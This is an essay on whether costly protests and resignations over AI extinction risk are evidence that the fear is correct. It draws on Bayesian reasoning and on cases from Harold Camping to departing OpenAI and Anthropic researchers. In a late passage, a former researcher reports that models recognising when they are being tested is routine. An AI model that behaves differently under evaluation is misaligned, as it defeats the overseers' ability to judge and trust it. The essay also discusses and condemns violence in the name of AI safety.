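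### A record of protest on other causes

Reichstadter's bridge climbs also raise the possibility that he is simply readier than most people to protest. These are his best-known acts since 2022.

| Date | Act | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 14-day hunger strike in Florida | Climate |
| June 2022 | 28 hours on the bridge | Abortion rights |
| September 2025 | 30-day hunger strike in San Francisco | AI |
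| May 2026 | Five days on the same bridge | War in Iran and AI |

The last protest had even more causes than the table shows. The Washington Examiner's *Frederick Douglass bridge protester climbs down after five days in the sky* quotes the protester's closing message, "End the Wars! Stop AI! Free DC!" He faced a federal charge of unlawful entry and a local charge of disobeying police. He told Washingtonian that being on the bridge also made him miss a San Francisco court date over his earlier AI protests.

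His four years of hunger, danger and prosecution make it even harder to doubt that he means what he says. But they also make his fast weaker evidence that he assigns a high probability to extinction.

The more causes a person will fast for, the less a fast for any one of them shows about how they see that cause. Suppose an observer wants to know whether a hunger striker thinks extinction is likely or merely possible. The numbers here are invented. If the striker is an accountant who has never protested before, the observer might put the chance of her fasting at 1 in 1,000 if she thinks extinction is likely and 1 in 50,000 if she thinks it is only possible, which gives a likelihood ratio of 50. For a seasoned activist who has fasted for many causes, the chances might be 30% and 15%, which gives a ratio of only 2.

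However, the court had already ended the right to abortion when he first climbed the bridge, and the war in Iran was going on when he climbed it again. He didn't need to forecast anything to object to either, so it would be unfair to treat the record as a string of false alarms. His willingness to act on existing harms is weak evidence of how probable a future harm must be before he acts on it.

Comparing his protests with one another may be more useful than comparing him with other people. He fasted about twice as long over AI as over the climate, and AI was the cause he put his career on hold for. This suggests that AI matters more to him than his other causes. He may think the danger is more probable, but he might equally think that it is larger, or that Anthropic is easier to influence than the targets of his other protests.

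### Testing a doomsday belief with money

Economists once measured more directly how strongly people believed the world was about to end. Harold Camping, a Christian radio broadcaster in California, had predicted that it would end on 21 May 2011, and some of his followers spent their savings advertising the date. Shortly before that day, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered followers a choice between a small sum now and a larger sum after 21 May (*The economics of faith*, 2016). Anyone who expected the world to end should have taken the smaller sum, because the later payment would be worthless.

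Participants could take $5 immediately or wait four weeks for a payment of up to $500. The researchers made the same offers to a comparison group of Seventh-day Adventists, who also believe that the world as we know it will end but had not accepted Camping's date. The two groups combined had only a few dozen people.

The Adventists were generally willing to wait for a modestly larger payment. Almost all of Camping's followers preferred $5 now to any later sum, including $500. The researchers concluded that the followers' beliefs were sincere and extreme, and that raising the price of acting on those beliefs did not change them.

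The price mattered because the study treats faith as something people may want less of when it costs more, as in Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God for its possible rewards. If the followers had professed the prophecy mainly for comfort or company, some of them should have taken the larger sum once it was large enough.

The choice also lets us estimate how confident they were. Someone who cares only about the money and trusts the researchers to pay will prefer $5 now only if $500 multiplied by the chance that the world survives is less than $5. That chance must be below 1%, so their credence in the prophecy must be above 99%. If they valued money four weeks away at half its amount, their credence would still have to be above 98%. A hunger strike is a far greater sacrifice than giving up $500, yet it could show a credence as low as 0.3%. The followers' choice is more informative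 because their reward depended directly on whether the prophecy was true, so observers didn't have to guess how altruistic they were or how much influence they thought they had.

The 99% figure rests on some assumptions. The Adventists' willingness to wait suggests that people generally trusted the researchers to pay, but Camping's followers may have trusted them less. They may also have wanted to prove their faith, to the researchers or to themselves. A follower with a 10% doubt would expect to lose only about $45 by taking the $5, which is not much for someone who has already given up far more for the prophecy, so larger sums would have made a better test. The experiment also measured only sincerity, which the followers showed about as convincingly as anyone could, and by 22 May their prophecy had proved false.

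The same method would work less well for AI, because hardly anyone who warns of extinction gives a specific date. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. To compensate for that risk, she should ask for about 11% more than she otherwise would on a payment due in ten years, or roughly 1% a year. The extra amount people want in return for waiting varies by much more than that, so her choices would look like those of someone unaware of the danger.

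### Why don't believers do more?

A common argument runs in the opposite direction, from the absence of drastic acts to the absence of belief. The title of one forum post puts the usual version in two sentences: *"If you really believed X, you would do violence about it. Therefore, not X."*

The suspicion that activists who avoid violence do not fully believe their own warnings is older than the AI debate. In 2007, John Lanchester wrote in the London Review of Books that it was "strange and striking" that climate activists had not turned to terrorism, since they felt as strongly as activists for other causes who had. He wondered whether, on some level, even those who cared most could not quite believe in climate change. Andreas Malm later opened *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* with this observation. As Butler described in the London Review of Books (2021), Malm used it to question the movement's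 insistence on pacifism, not its sincerity.

The argument is more persuasive when applied to nonviolent protest. An altruist who thinks extinction is 50% likely, and gives a fast a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it, should expect to save 160 life-years by fasting, four times what they would lose by dying. Yet hundreds of researchers and executives have signed statements about the risk of extinction, and only a handful of people have gone on hunger strike. Reichstadter seems to have had something like this in mind in *Day 16 Hunger Strike*. When the interviewer asked why Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction, was not fasting too, Reichstadter replied, "People can find many different reasons not to do things."

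Yudkowsky's answer concerns violence and is mostly about $q$. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) argues that a ban on superhuman AI would have to hold everywhere, because a system built in one country could kill people in all the others. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. If Google closed all its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies, which would also buy the chips. Attacking a person or a company would therefore save nobody, and it would also be wrong. Yudkowsky compares the idea to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which doesn't work however certain the diagnosis is.

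Violence could also make things worse. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* warns that AI companies would shut out anyone sympathetic to safety concerns, and that cautious researchers would avoid a field associated with attacks. *You can't trust violence* (2026) adds that violence would give governments a reason to crack down on dissent and would make international cooperation harder. If so, $q$ is negative, and the more likely a protester thinks extinction is, the more reason they have to stay peaceful. Raising the probability of extinction by one percentage point would lose 3.2 billion life-years in expectation, even if that probability was already 98%.

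Moral limits also hold people back. Most people would not kill an innocent person to save five others, and nobody takes this as proof that they doubt the five are in danger. Some of Yudkowsky's readers wanted him to put more emphasis on moral limits, because arguing that violence wouldn't work could suggest that violence would be fine if it did. One of those readers says Yudkowsky has rejected that interpretation.

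These replies deal with violence, but they don't explain why so few believers take drastic steps that are peaceful and legal. No moral rule forbids a hunger strike. Yudkowsky's point that others would carry on applies to peaceful acts too, but not equally to all of them. He says shutting down 5% of AI research would only postpone extinction slightly. Yet postponing it by a single day would give eight billion people about 22 million life-years in total, so a peaceful protest that achieved this would be well worth a fast. To explain why so few believers fast, his defenders have to argue that one person's protest would normally cause no delay at all.

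People who fear extinction may not protest because they expect too few others to join them. Suppose 1,000 researchers at a company all think that extinction is 50% likely, and that the company would have to stop if 400 of them walked out together. A researcher who expects only ten colleagues to leave would lose her job without stopping the company, so she stays. The others reason the same way, and nobody leaves. An outsider who sees 1,000 people at their desks may conclude that they aren't worried, when each is only waiting for the rest. Yudkowsky makes a similar comparison with the years after 1945, when people who feared nuclear war built a coalition for international controls rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines, because only controls that bound every country could help.

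Ordinary selfishness explains much of the rest. By the table above, someone who values a year of a stranger's life at a thousandth of a year of their own would not fast, however likely they thought extinction was. If most people who fear AI are like this, their failure to go on hunger strike is evidence of how much they care about strangers, but almost no evidence of what they expect to happen.

Violence from people worried about AI is also no longer absent. In 2026, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *You can't trust violence* condemns the attack and calls it the first violent incident in the name of AI safety that its author knew of. The accused had accepted the idea that people prove their beliefs through violence. According to the criminal complaint, as quoted by a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, he had written that he must "lead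 by example and show that I am fully sincere in my message".

By Bayes' rule, if peacefulness is evidence against belief, an attack must be evidence for it. Neither is strong evidence about most believers. Suppose 1 in 10,000 sincere believers would ever turn violent, compared with 1 in a million people who only pretend to believe. One person's peacefulness is then almost equally probable either way, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.9999. Complete peace among 10,000 professed believers would be stronger evidence that they were pretending, because its probability would be 37% if they were all sincere and 99% if they were all pretending. But a single attack ends the complete peace, and it shows what the attacker believed but little about the other 9,999.

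## Why a sincere belief may still be false

A sincere belief is weaker evidence the more likely the person would have been to hold it even if it were false.

### How much a protest can add

Let $r_1$ be the chance that a person believes a claim if it is true, and $r_0$ the chance that they believe it if it is false. Let $s$ be the chance that a believer protests, and $f$ the chance that a non-believer does. If the claim is true, a protest can come about in two ways. The person may believe the claim and protest, which has probability $r_1 s$, or may protest without believing it, which has probability $(1 - r_1) f$. The same reasoning with $r_0$ gives the chance of a protest if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is one total divided by the other:

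$$\frac{r_1 s + (1 - r_1) f}{r_0 s + (1 - r_0) f}$$

A higher cost deters both believers and non-believers, so $s$ and $f$ both fall. If the protest is a costly signal, $f$ falls much faster. Once $f$ is tiny compared with $s$, the terms containing $f$ hardly matter, $s$ cancels, and the likelihood ratio is close to $r_1/r_0$. This is the reliability ratio, or how much more likely a person is to hold a belief if it is true than if it is false. If the reliability ratio is above 1, the likelihood ratio can approach but never exceed it, because protesters who don't believe the claim can only dilute the evidence.

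Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person has a 60% chance of believing in the danger if it is real and a 30% chance if it is not, so the reliability ratio is 2. The observer is initially 5% confident that the danger is real.

| | Cheap statement | Costly protest |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a believer does it ($s$) | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Chance that a non-believer does it ($f$) | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| Chance of seeing it if the claim is true | 0.38 | 0.00604 |
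| Chance of seeing it if the claim is false | 0.29 | 0.00307 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.31 | 1.97 |
| Observer's credence afterwards | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The costly protest is 40 times stronger evidence of sincerity than the easy statement. A believer is 100 times as likely as a non-believer to undertake the protest, but only 2.5 times as likely to make the statement. Yet seeing the protest instead of the statement raises the observer's probability that the claim about AI is true by only about three percentage points. A protest so harsh that only one non-believer in a million would try it would raise that probability to 9.5%, the most that any sacrifice could achieve.

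The protester would have to be more reliable to change the observer's belief further. The next table uses the same two acts, with $r_1$ still at 0.6, and varies only how often people like the protester would believe in the danger if it weren't real.

| Chance of believing if false ($r_0$) | Reliability ratio | Credence after cheap statement | Credence after costly protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
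| 0.3 | 2 | 6.5% | 9.4% |
| 0.06 | 10 | 8.4% | 31% |
| 0.01 | 60 | 9.0% | 62% |

A protester's sacrifice matters a great deal in the bottom row. A person there would almost never hold the belief by mistake, so the main doubt is whether they really hold it, and the sacrifice removes that doubt. The sacrifice doesn't matter in the top row, because a person there would hold the belief whether or not it was true, so their sincerity is no evidence for it.

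Nobody knows these numbers for a real protester, but some facts bear on them. To the extent that Guido Reichstadter's belief rests on researchers' warnings, it can't be a better guide to the danger than those warnings. If someone has made many forecasts, an observer could check how the earlier ones turned out. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* does this for Eliezer Yudkowsky. It argues, among other things, that the case for a very fast take-off, a sudden leap in what AI can do, had too many gaps in the early 2000s to justify much confidence. But after commenters offered a kinder reading of another of its examples, the author wanted to add caveats to that example or drop it. A handful of old forecasts gives only a rough idea of someone's reliability, and people who dislike the forecaster tend to read them more harshly.

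### When cost does more than reveal belief

The ceiling rests on an assumption, which is that cost affects the observer only by showing what the protester believes. In the formula, believers who are right and believers who are wrong have the same chance $s$ of protesting. Suppose instead that the chance is $s_1$ for those who are right and $s_0$ for those who are wrong. If hardly any non-believers protest, the likelihood ratio becomes roughly

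$$\frac{r_1}{r_0} \times \frac{s_1}{s_0}$$

$s_1$ and $s_0$ may differ, for one reason, because people who are about to lose a lot may check their reasoning first. If checking led half of the mistaken believers to change their minds, but only a tenth of the correct ones, $s_1/s_0$ would be 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. The ceiling in the example would then rise from 2 to 3.6.

Protests that require a large sacrifice may also select for people with stronger private evidence. Suppose half of believers have seen alarming results inside a laboratory if the danger is real, but only a tenth have if it isn't. Suppose also that believers who have seen such results have a 1% chance of protesting, and the rest have a 0.1% chance. Believers are then 2.9 times as likely to protest if the danger is real as if it isn't, and the ceiling rises to 5.8. This could apply to a researcher such as Jacob Coxon, who resigned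 from Anthropic, but hardly to someone who has only read about AI.

Overconfidence, by contrast, can make protest weaker evidence of the danger. Careless people are more likely to pick up false beliefs, and they may also be more willing to risk their health for them. Suppose a quarter of believers are overconfident when the danger is real and half are overconfident when it isn't. If the overconfident are again ten times as willing to protest, $s_1/s_0$ is about 0.59, and the ceiling falls to 1.2, below the 1.31 for the low-effort statement. In that case a hunger strike would be worse evidence of the danger than an online petition, even though it would be far better evidence of sincerity.

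Observers can't easily tell which of these effects is strongest. Losing their savings did not lead Harold Camping's followers to find the mistake in his prophecy, so a high cost doesn't guarantee careful checking. It is more useful to find out what a particular protester did before acting and what he or she was in a position to know.

### When the reasons are public

Suppose the neighbour with the umbrella bases his expectation of rain solely on the forecast in the morning paper. A woman who sees only the umbrella learns something about the weather. But if she has read the same forecast, it screens off the umbrella, meaning that she learns nothing more about the rain from seeing him carry it, however much he hates doing so.

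For a claim $H$, a protester's reasons $R$ and the protest $E$, screening off means that

$$P(H \mid R, E) = P(H \mid R)$$

Reichstadter and Elliot Callender have published their reasons, and researchers have set out the arguments about extinction at much greater length. An observer who can follow those arguments should therefore examine them and give little extra weight to the fast. Suppose she starts with a 5% probability that the danger is real, and finds the arguments five times as probable if it is real as if it is not. Her probability rises to 21%. If she then doubled the odds because somebody who accepts the same arguments has stopped eating, she would reach 34%, but the extra 13 points would come from counting the same evidence twice.

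A protester's belief adds no evidence beyond the reasons for it only if the observer knows all of those reasons and can judge them as well as the protester can. Experts often know of objections that a published argument leaves out, or have a feel for which steps are weak. A layperson who cannot judge a technical argument still has reason to consider who believes it.

People with *epistemic learned helplessness* don't act on an argument just because they can't answer it. The essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* gives the example of the simulation argument, which suggests that we may be living inside a computer. The essay says its writer has never heard a coherent argument against it or met anyone who fully accepts it, and calls this reluctance commendable. A reader who treats the case that AI could cause extinction in the same way isn't necessarily being lazy. If false arguments often sound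 convincing to her, finding an argument convincing is weak evidence that it is true. A hunger strike doesn't solve this problem, because the person fasting may have been convinced by the same argument and may be no better at judging it than she is.

### The argument from martyrdom

The idea that a sacrifice proves a claim is much older than AI. Its best-known form concerns the apostles, the closest followers of Jesus:

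1. The apostles said they had seen Jesus alive after his execution.
2. They died rather than take it back.
3. Nobody dies for something they know to be false.
4. Therefore, the apostles believed what they said.
5. People in their position would not have believed it unless it had happened.
6. Therefore, it happened.

For most of the apostles, the accounts of their deaths come from much later, which leaves open whether they died for their testimony. If the authorities would have killed them even after they recanted, their deaths would show little about what they believed. It is reasonable to generalise that nobody dies for a known lie, which amounts to saying that $f$ is close to zero.

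Even if all of this is right, the apostles' deaths show only that they were sincere. The argument also depends on their reliability ratio, meaning whether people in their position could have been mistaken, and their deaths are not evidence about that.

In the *Pensées*, Pascal compared the biblical history of Moses with Chinese histories that seemed to go back further than the Bible allowed. He said he believed only histories whose witnesses would let their throats be cut. Willingness to die would help rule out invention, a real worry with ancient histories. It would do less to rule out honest error, but Pascal was talking about witnesses, who are more likely to be right about an event than people who were not there.

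In section 53 of *The Antichrist*, Nietzsche doubts that any martyr has ever had anything to do with truth, and asks whether a cause becomes worth more because someone has died for it. He also complains that inferring truth from sacrifice has held back inquiry, because people who are impressed by a death stop testing what the dead person said. In section 55, he asks whether there is any real difference between a lie and a conviction.

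Nietzsche is right that a martyr's death adds no evidence once we are sure the martyr was sincere. But his claim that martyrs have nothing to do with truth implies that their reliability ratio is 1, which can't be true of all of them. A sailor who would rather die than deny that his ship struck a rock is very probably right about the rock. The difference between a lie and a conviction also matters to an observer, because honest people are more likely than liars to pass on what they have seen.

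Most martyrs have died for something they inferred or accepted from others, not something they saw, and such beliefs are easier to get wrong. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I's government burned nearly 300 Protestants, and Elizabeth I's government later executed well over 100 Catholics. Many on each side could have escaped death by giving up their faith. The two sides disagreed about whether the bread at Mass becomes the body of Christ, which neither could settle by looking at the bread. At least one side must have died for a false belief.

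Nobody has seen AI cause human extinction, so anyone who fasts over it is acting on an inference, as any warning about something new must. But a protester may have seen some of the evidence firsthand. An employee who watched a company skip a safety test could testify to that from experience, while still only inferring that extinction is likely. Observers should then give the sacrifice different weight as evidence for each claim.

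### The Millerites

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher from New York State, worked out the date of Christ's return from a verse in the Book of Daniel about a sanctuary that would be cleansed after 2,300 days. He read the days as years and the cleansing as the end of the present world. He began the count in 457 BC, when a Persian king issued a decree about Jerusalem. There was no year 0, so the 2,300 years ended in 1844. One of Miller's followers, Samuel Snow, narrowed the date to 22 October.

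Tens of thousands of people believed William Miller's prediction that Christ would return on 22 October 1844. Some farmers left their crops in the fields that autumn, and some shopkeepers closed their businesses or gave away their goods. On 23 October they had to go back to whatever they still had. One group decided that the date had been right but that the event had taken place in heaven. The Seventh-day Adventist Church grew from that group, and its members served as the comparison group in the experiment on Camping's followers.

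Miller's followers who let their harvests rot gave very strong evidence that they were sincere. But their belief came from a calculation based on a verse in Daniel, and the calculation would have given the same date whether or not the world was about to end. They were therefore just as likely to believe in the date if it was false as if it was true, which means the reliability ratio was 1. Their sacrifices were no evidence that the date was right, however many people made them.

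The comparison with AI protesters is also weakest here. Their fears respond at least partly to what AI systems can do. If the systems had stopped improving in 2020, fewer people would now be fasting outside Anthropic. So their reliability ratio is probably above 1, but it is unclear how far above, because progress in AI could alarm people whether or not it was leading to extinction.

### The engineers who left General Electric

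On 2 February 1976, Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California, and, according to Committee to Bridge the Gap's *In Memoriam*, immediately began campaigning for a ballot measure against new nuclear plants. Minor had worked on safety and control systems and Hubbard on control rooms, while Bridenbaugh had led an industry group reviewing the containment structures meant to hold in radiation after an accident.

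According to Time's *The San Jose Three*, the three engineers had made up their minds in December and planned the announcement with the head of a campaign group for maximum effect. All four belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, an organisation that taught reverence for life. Time reported that nobody doubted the engineers' sincerity, but Bridenbaugh, one of the three, admitted that the foundation's classes might have "sensitized" them to the hazards. If the classes would have made them fear even safe reactors, their protest was weaker evidence of danger than their expertise suggested. Their shared membership also makes it harder to treat them as three separate witnesses.

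The engineers had set out their concerns in testimony to Congress, so the regulator could ignore their sacrifice and examine their reasons instead of guessing how reliable they were. Two weeks after the resignations, the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked its independent safety committee to find out whether the three had raised any issues that the committee didn't know about. The request also covered Pollard, an engineer who had left the NRC's own staff. Five working groups divided up the testimony.

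At the hearing recorded in Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Working Group No. 4* (1976), a General Electric manager said that the engineers and other critics had not come up with "a single new issue". Minutes later, a colleague discussed one and agreed that it was new to the committee. It concerned the nozzles that spray water over the reactor core if a pipe breaks. General Electric had measured how the water spread in air, but in 1974 a Swedish manufacturer found that steam could change the shape of a nozzle's spray cone. General Electric tested its own nozzles and found that some cones narrowed considerably while others hardly changed. It argued that the sprays overlapped enough to keep the core cool anyway.

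In April, Moeller (1976) gave the committee's own verdict in *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony Before the Joint Committee*, confirming that the four engineers' concerns were "for the most part" not new and listing six that were. The NRC's staff had already looked at four of the six and found no problem. The staff saw no significant safety concern with the spray nozzles, but more study was under way. The committee had never received the minutes of a 1974 discussion about the nozzles between General Electric and the staff.

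Two of the six look better in hindsight. One was the need to update the simulators used to train operators, which was among the four that the staff had dismissed. The other was the lack of standard control rooms. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania misread their reactor's condition, and part of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident criticised both the operators' training and the design of the control room.

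Bridenbaugh was particularly worried about the Mark I, an early General Electric containment. According to the NRC's *Item A-7*, tests for a later design had revealed forces from the containment's pool of water that the Mark I's designers hadn't considered, so the regulator had each Mark I reassessed. In 1986, Harold Denton, a senior NRC official, said publicly that he had less confidence in General Electric's containments than in larger ones of another type. In March 2011, a tsunami cut the power at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where five of the six reactors had Mark I containments. Mosk (2011) described the disaster as the ultimate test of the design that had led Bridenbaugh to resign. General Electric replied that the reactors had "performed as designed".

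Three of those reactors melted down and released radiation, so the doubts about how a Mark I would cope with a severe accident were well founded. But they melted down after a long loss of power, which Bridenbaugh had not predicted, rather than after the pipe breaks at issue in 1976. The engineers' broadest claim was that reactors and nuclear weapons endangered "the future of all life on this planet", as Minor wrote in his resignation letter, which a student newspaper in New Zealand printed as *Gregory Minor* (1976). No reactor accident in the fifty years since has come close to that. The engineers gave both kinds of warning when they resigned, but the warning about the fate of the Earth, which they had to infer, was much weaker than those about equipment they had worked on.

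### Parnas and the missile shield

In 1983, President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars"), set up a panel to advise on its computing needs. David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked with the military for years, resigned from the panel on 28 June 1985.

Members of the "Star Wars" panel were paid $1,000 a day, only for the days they worked, so quitting cost David Parnas a real but bearable amount of income. He also risked his name. "I'm willing to stake my professional reputation on this," he said in the Los Angeles Times article *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*. He would lose that reputation only if he turned out to be wrong, which gave him a reason to be careful. Hunger doesn't give a hunger striker the same reason, because he suffers it whether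 or not he is right. Parnas had reached his conclusion after two weeks of writing papers on the problems.

Those papers were the most useful part of his protest. Parnas (1985) published all eight in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* so that readers could judge his reasons. His main argument was that nobody could have good grounds for trusting the missile-defense software before an attack, even if it happened to work. The software would have to track missiles and tell warheads from decoys, without anyone knowing in advance how the enemy's weapons would behave or which of the system's own sensors would survive. Large programs become reliable only after people use them under realistic conditions and fix what goes wrong. Nobody could rehearse a full nuclear attack, and a real one would be over before programmers could correct anything.

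Other experts disagreed. Charles Seitz, a computer scientist on the same panel, was not convinced that the system was feasible or that it was infeasible. *Statement on SDI* (1985), an unsigned text among the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, denied that computer science sets any limit on how many lines of correct code people can write. It cited AT&T's telephone-switching software, which had nearly 50 million lines, and accused the critics of exaggerating the relevance of their expertise. That is a fair reply to anyone who thought the program was too long. It is weaker against Parnas, who worried mainly about testing, because AT&T could test its software on ordinary calls and repair it.

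An observer in 1985 could compare these arguments without asking how much Parnas had given up. Unlike a resignation, the arguments can also be checked again later. Two of his essays held that neither AI nor automatic programming would solve the problem, and those deserve another look now that AI writes a great deal of software. The essay on why the system would be untrustworthy holds up better, because it is still impossible to rehearse a nuclear war.

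The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study for Congress, also called dependable software a "formidable challenge" because realistic testing is difficult. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work*, the study concluded that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used. This supports Parnas, but not quite independently, because he sat on the study's advisory panel, as did Seitz.

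The government never built the shield, so nobody found out whether it would have worked. Its successor, Golden Dome, is still at an early stage. *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone* (Breaking Defense, August 2026) reported that the Pentagon would decide whether to produce space-based interceptors only after companies had shown they were feasible. An official told DefenseScoop (2026) that recent Golden Dome tests were meant partly to validate software. Those tests may show that the parts work together, but a test against targets the testers chose cannot settle Parnas's objection. Four decades have not proved him wrong, but the event his prediction was about has never happened.

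### Why these cases give no base rate

We can't estimate how often costly warnings are true by scoring the Millerites as wrong, Parnas as roughly right and the engineers as somewhere in between, because these cases are well known for reasons connected with how they turned out. People remember the Millerites because their prediction failed so completely. ABC News ran its story about Bridenbaugh four days after the earthquake that led to the Fukushima disaster. It would not have run a story that week about an engineer who resigned in 1976 over a design that never caused trouble.

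Selective memory can make costly warnings look much more reliable than they were. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 such warnings were right. If people remember half of the correct ones and one in 20 of the others, they remember 50 that were right and 45 that were wrong. Most of the warnings they remember were right, although nine in ten of all the warnings were false. A writer who collects examples of failed doomsday movements can just as easily create the opposite impression.

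A real base rate would require a list of costly warnings compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, and a rule for deciding which warnings were right. That rule would be hard to write because some warnings prevent the harm they predict and then look mistaken. Even a good list would give only the share of warnings that came true. Estimating a reliability ratio would also require data on the beliefs of equally well-informed people who never protested.

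Observers also can't judge how reliable warnings of human extinction are from past predictions. All of those predictions failed, but observers would find this however reliable the people making them were, because a correct prediction would have left nobody to check.

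## Researchers who resign and give up equity

Resigning from an AI company, unlike fasting outside one, is open only to employees, who see test results, plans and arguments that the company doesn't publish. Even an observer who has read every public argument can therefore learn something from a resignation. Confidentiality agreements often forbid employees to describe this private evidence, so a resignation may be the only sign of it that reaches the public.

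Employees also tend to know the subject better. Someone who has trained large models can tell which steps in a technical argument are weak. But that expertise is narrow, and a person can know how a model learns without knowing how a conflict between people and machines would go.

Employees also usually have a financial interest in believing that the work is safe and should continue, because part of their pay is equity. The hypothetical outsider from earlier has a 60% chance of believing in the danger if it is real and a 30% chance if it isn't, which gives a reliability ratio of 2. An employee who would rather not believe in it might have chances of 40% and 10%, a ratio of 4. The employee is less likely to believe in the danger either way, but that belief is stronger evidence because the employee had a reason to avoid it.

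### Statements against interest

Courts have long relied on a similar idea. American federal courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court that one side offers to prove that the statement is true. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for statements against interest. If the speaker can't testify, a court may admit a statement that was so financially damaging or legally risky to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they "believed it to be true".

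Those words describe sincerity. The committee that drafted the rule linked sincerity to accuracy by assuming that people don't say damaging things about themselves "unless satisfied for good reason that they are true". It expected people to check a claim before hurting themselves by making it, which is one way a high cost could make a protest better evidence of the danger.

The assumption works well for debts. If a shopkeeper said before he died that he still owed a supplier $5,000, the remark was against his interest, and he could hardly have been wrong about it. But the exception also requires the speaker to have firsthand knowledge, so it would not cover the shopkeeper's prediction that every business on the street would fail within a year, even if making that prediction had ruined his own business.

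Another limit comes from *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a man's rental car, and he told an agent that it belonged to Williamson. The Supreme Court held that the exception covers only the remarks that damage the speaker, not the ones around them, because people who confess often mix in claims that shift the blame.

A resigning researcher's statement can be just as mixed, combining an admission ("I helped to build this"), an accusation ("My employer is reckless") and a forecast ("AI will kill everyone"). Giving up equity makes it more credible that the researcher believes all three, but the researcher has firsthand knowledge of only the first and perhaps the second. Even when a statement passes every test, the rule only allows the jury to hear it, and the jury can still decide that it is false.

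### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecasting. He left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, which they already owned.

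Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left, although he expected to lose his equity by refusing. The New York Times later valued the equity at about $1.7 million, and he said that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

Vox reported the terms in May 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI wide power to take equity back. Within days, OpenAI began releasing former employees from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

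He did not lose the money in the end, but that hardly weakens the signal, because its strength depends on the loss he expected when he refused. His expected loss was $1.7 million if he was sure that OpenAI would carry out its threat, and $850,000 if he thought there was an even chance that it would back down. Even the smaller sum is far more than most people would pay to be able to criticise a former employer.

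Kokotajlo gained the freedom to speak in return. In June 2024, he told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in India without waiting for approval from a safety board that the two companies shared. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. Kokotajlo had been well placed to know about the test, and someone else could check his claim. He also told the newspaper that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%, an estimate that no company record could confirm.

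The agreements also made other people's silence hard to interpret. Some former employees stood to lose a great deal of money if they criticised OpenAI, and the agreement forbade them to mention that it existed. Before Vox published the terms, an outsider who noticed how few former employees criticised the company might therefore have concluded that most of them were satisfied.

### Jacob Coxon and Anthropic

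On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from large amounts of text, and Coxon had worked on it for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He also said he was leaving the industry.

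Coxon gave more details in an interview with Axios. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and employees have to stay for six before their equity vests, so he kept none of it. He still held equity in OpenAI.

According to some accounts, Coxon worked at Anthropic for as little as six weeks. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complained of lies about how long Coxon had worked there and suspected that they came from an inaccurate AI-generated profile. The dispute matters little here because Coxon would have left with no Anthropic equity either way, although he would have been further from vesting after only six weeks.

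What he had seen matters much more. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what competition would lead to. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. That is a forecast of the company's behavior, and his warnings about the technology were forecasts too. In one post, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), he wrote that AIs "will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything".

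Coxon's answer removes one of the main reasons for giving an insider's act extra weight, which is that he might have witnessed something terrible and not been free to describe it. He could have encouraged that suspicion with a few hints, which would have been more alarming than his actual answer and impossible to check. Because he was candid instead, the rest of what he says is easier to trust.

He did report some things from experience. He said that models knowing when someone is testing them was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He also thought people at the labs were sometimes too afraid of rivals, and that this fear helped them justify pushing ahead. He wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but that he had heard the same people express fear. Marcus considers this account of their state of mind the most important part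 of the posts, because someone who has worked at both companies can presumably testify to what people there think.

### What Hubinger and Amodei replied

Within hours, a senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, confirmed that part. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. "Jacob is correct here," he posted, adding that people at the company believe AI could kill all humans. His personal estimate of the chance was ">10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one.

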